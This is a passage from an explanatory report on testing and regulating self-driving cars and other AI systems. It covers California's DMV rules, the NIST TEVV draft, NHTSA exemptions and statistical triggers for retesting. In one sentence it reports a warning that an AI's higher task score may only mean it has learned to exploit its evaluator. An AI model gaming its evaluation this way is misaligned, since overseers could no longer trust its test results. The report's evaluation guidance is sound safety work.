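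This differs sharply from the UN approach. A fixed test gives every company the same target and is easy to enforce, but developers can tune their cars to pass it. A safety case can cover a new design or an unusual city, but its value depends on whether the reviewer has the skill and access to challenge it. The two would work best together, with fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case for the conditions those tests leave out.

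California's rules for self-driving vehicles already combine test mileage with a safety case. According to the California DMV, companies have to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to offer a commercial service. They must drive 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case that covers hardware, software and operations. If a car has no serious failure in 50,000 miles, its failure rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles. If 5% of those miles were in rain, its failure rate in rain could be as high as one in about 830 miles. The mileage is therefore only a minimum, and the safety case has to supply most of the evidence.

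The rules, adopted four months after the San Francisco blackout, also set training and permit requirements for remote staff. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that, from the same date, police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

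In its filing to the state's other robotaxi regulator, San Francisco's SFMTA asked that companies also give local authorities the number, length and location of their cars' stoppages on request. With those figures, a city could check a company's emergency plan against what happened in the last emergency.

#### The NIST draft

Developers of other AI systems can use draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a method for designing assessments of many kinds of AI, including language models and agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The public could comment on the draft until 6 October 2026.

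Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages: state the objectives, build an evaluation that suits the setting, take the measurements and question the resulting evidence. For the booking agent, the objective could be to prevent false confirmations. The team would then build the test in which the booking tool reports success but books nothing, count the false confirmations, and ask whether the test's 20 requests resemble those of real customers. Developers who use the framework still have to choose their own pass marks.

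### When old evidence expires

Test results can become out of date when the model, its instructions, its documents or its tools change, or when its surroundings or hardware change. For example, a city may install a new kind of crossing signal, or a camera's lens may turn cloudy with age.

A company that releases software every month cannot drive 275 million miles on each version, even with 3,000 cars, so some of its evidence about rare failures will always come from older versions. The team has to explain in the safety case why that evidence is still valid after each change, and then test the explanation. It can replay recorded drives through the old and new versions and review every case where they act differently.

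US regulators have begun to allow for such changes. Some driverless vehicles need an exemption from ordinary vehicle standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used to set fixed terms for an exempted vehicle's whole life. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach, in which the agency can first allow a small, limited service and then change the terms as the system develops or safety problems appear.

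For software that updates itself, Pan and colleagues recommend giving each lasting update a version number and an independent test, and having a person confirm any change that could have serious effects. They warn that a higher task score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit its evaluator.

A developer whose product uses another company's model may not know when that model changes. To check, the developer can run a small, fixed set of tasks every day and compare the results. If an agent that normally passes 98 of 100 tasks passes only 85, the developer has a reason to stop relying on its earlier test results, even if the provider hasn't announced a change.

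### Field signals that should trigger a retest

A team should choose its triggers before release, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat each bad week as an exception. The figures below are illustrative.

| Change or signal | Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions or tool | Any change | The full test set |
| Wider operating limits | A new city, road type or rain limit | All tests that depend on the new conditions |
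| Larger fleet | 25% more cars since the last test | Remote helpers, emergency calls and suspension of service |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Twice the usual rate of alarms for a week | The detector, on recent recordings |
| Requests for help | 50% more per 1,000 km | The cause of the requests, then the helpers under load |
| Severe event | One | The same situation and variations on it, before normal service resumes |

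Fleet size is on the list because a larger fleet can invalidate a test result even if the car hasn't changed, as happened with Waymo's checks at dark traffic signals. Koopman and Cummings told Insurance Journal that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

For common events, the team has to distinguish a real change from chance variation. Suppose a fleet averages two unsafe stops a week, at random times, and the team starts a retest when a week's count reaches a limit.

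| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stops in a week | 19 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| 7 stops in a week | More than 4 years | 9 weeks |

The lower limit is better if a retest takes a day and an unsafe stop can kill somebody, while the higher one may suit a minor fault that takes a month to investigate. Both calculations assume that the fleet drives about the same distance every week, so the team needs to adjust the limit when mileage changes. California's new reports will include miles driven as well as system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, so the state should be able to calculate similar rates.

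The response can begin before the retest is complete. Pan and colleagues recommend scaling the response to the severity of the risk, from keeping more detailed logs to asking a person for confirmation, blocking an action or isolating the system. If a robotaxi makes more late detections in rain, the company could lower its rain limit from 11 to 5 mm/h that day and restore it only after the car passes the tests again.
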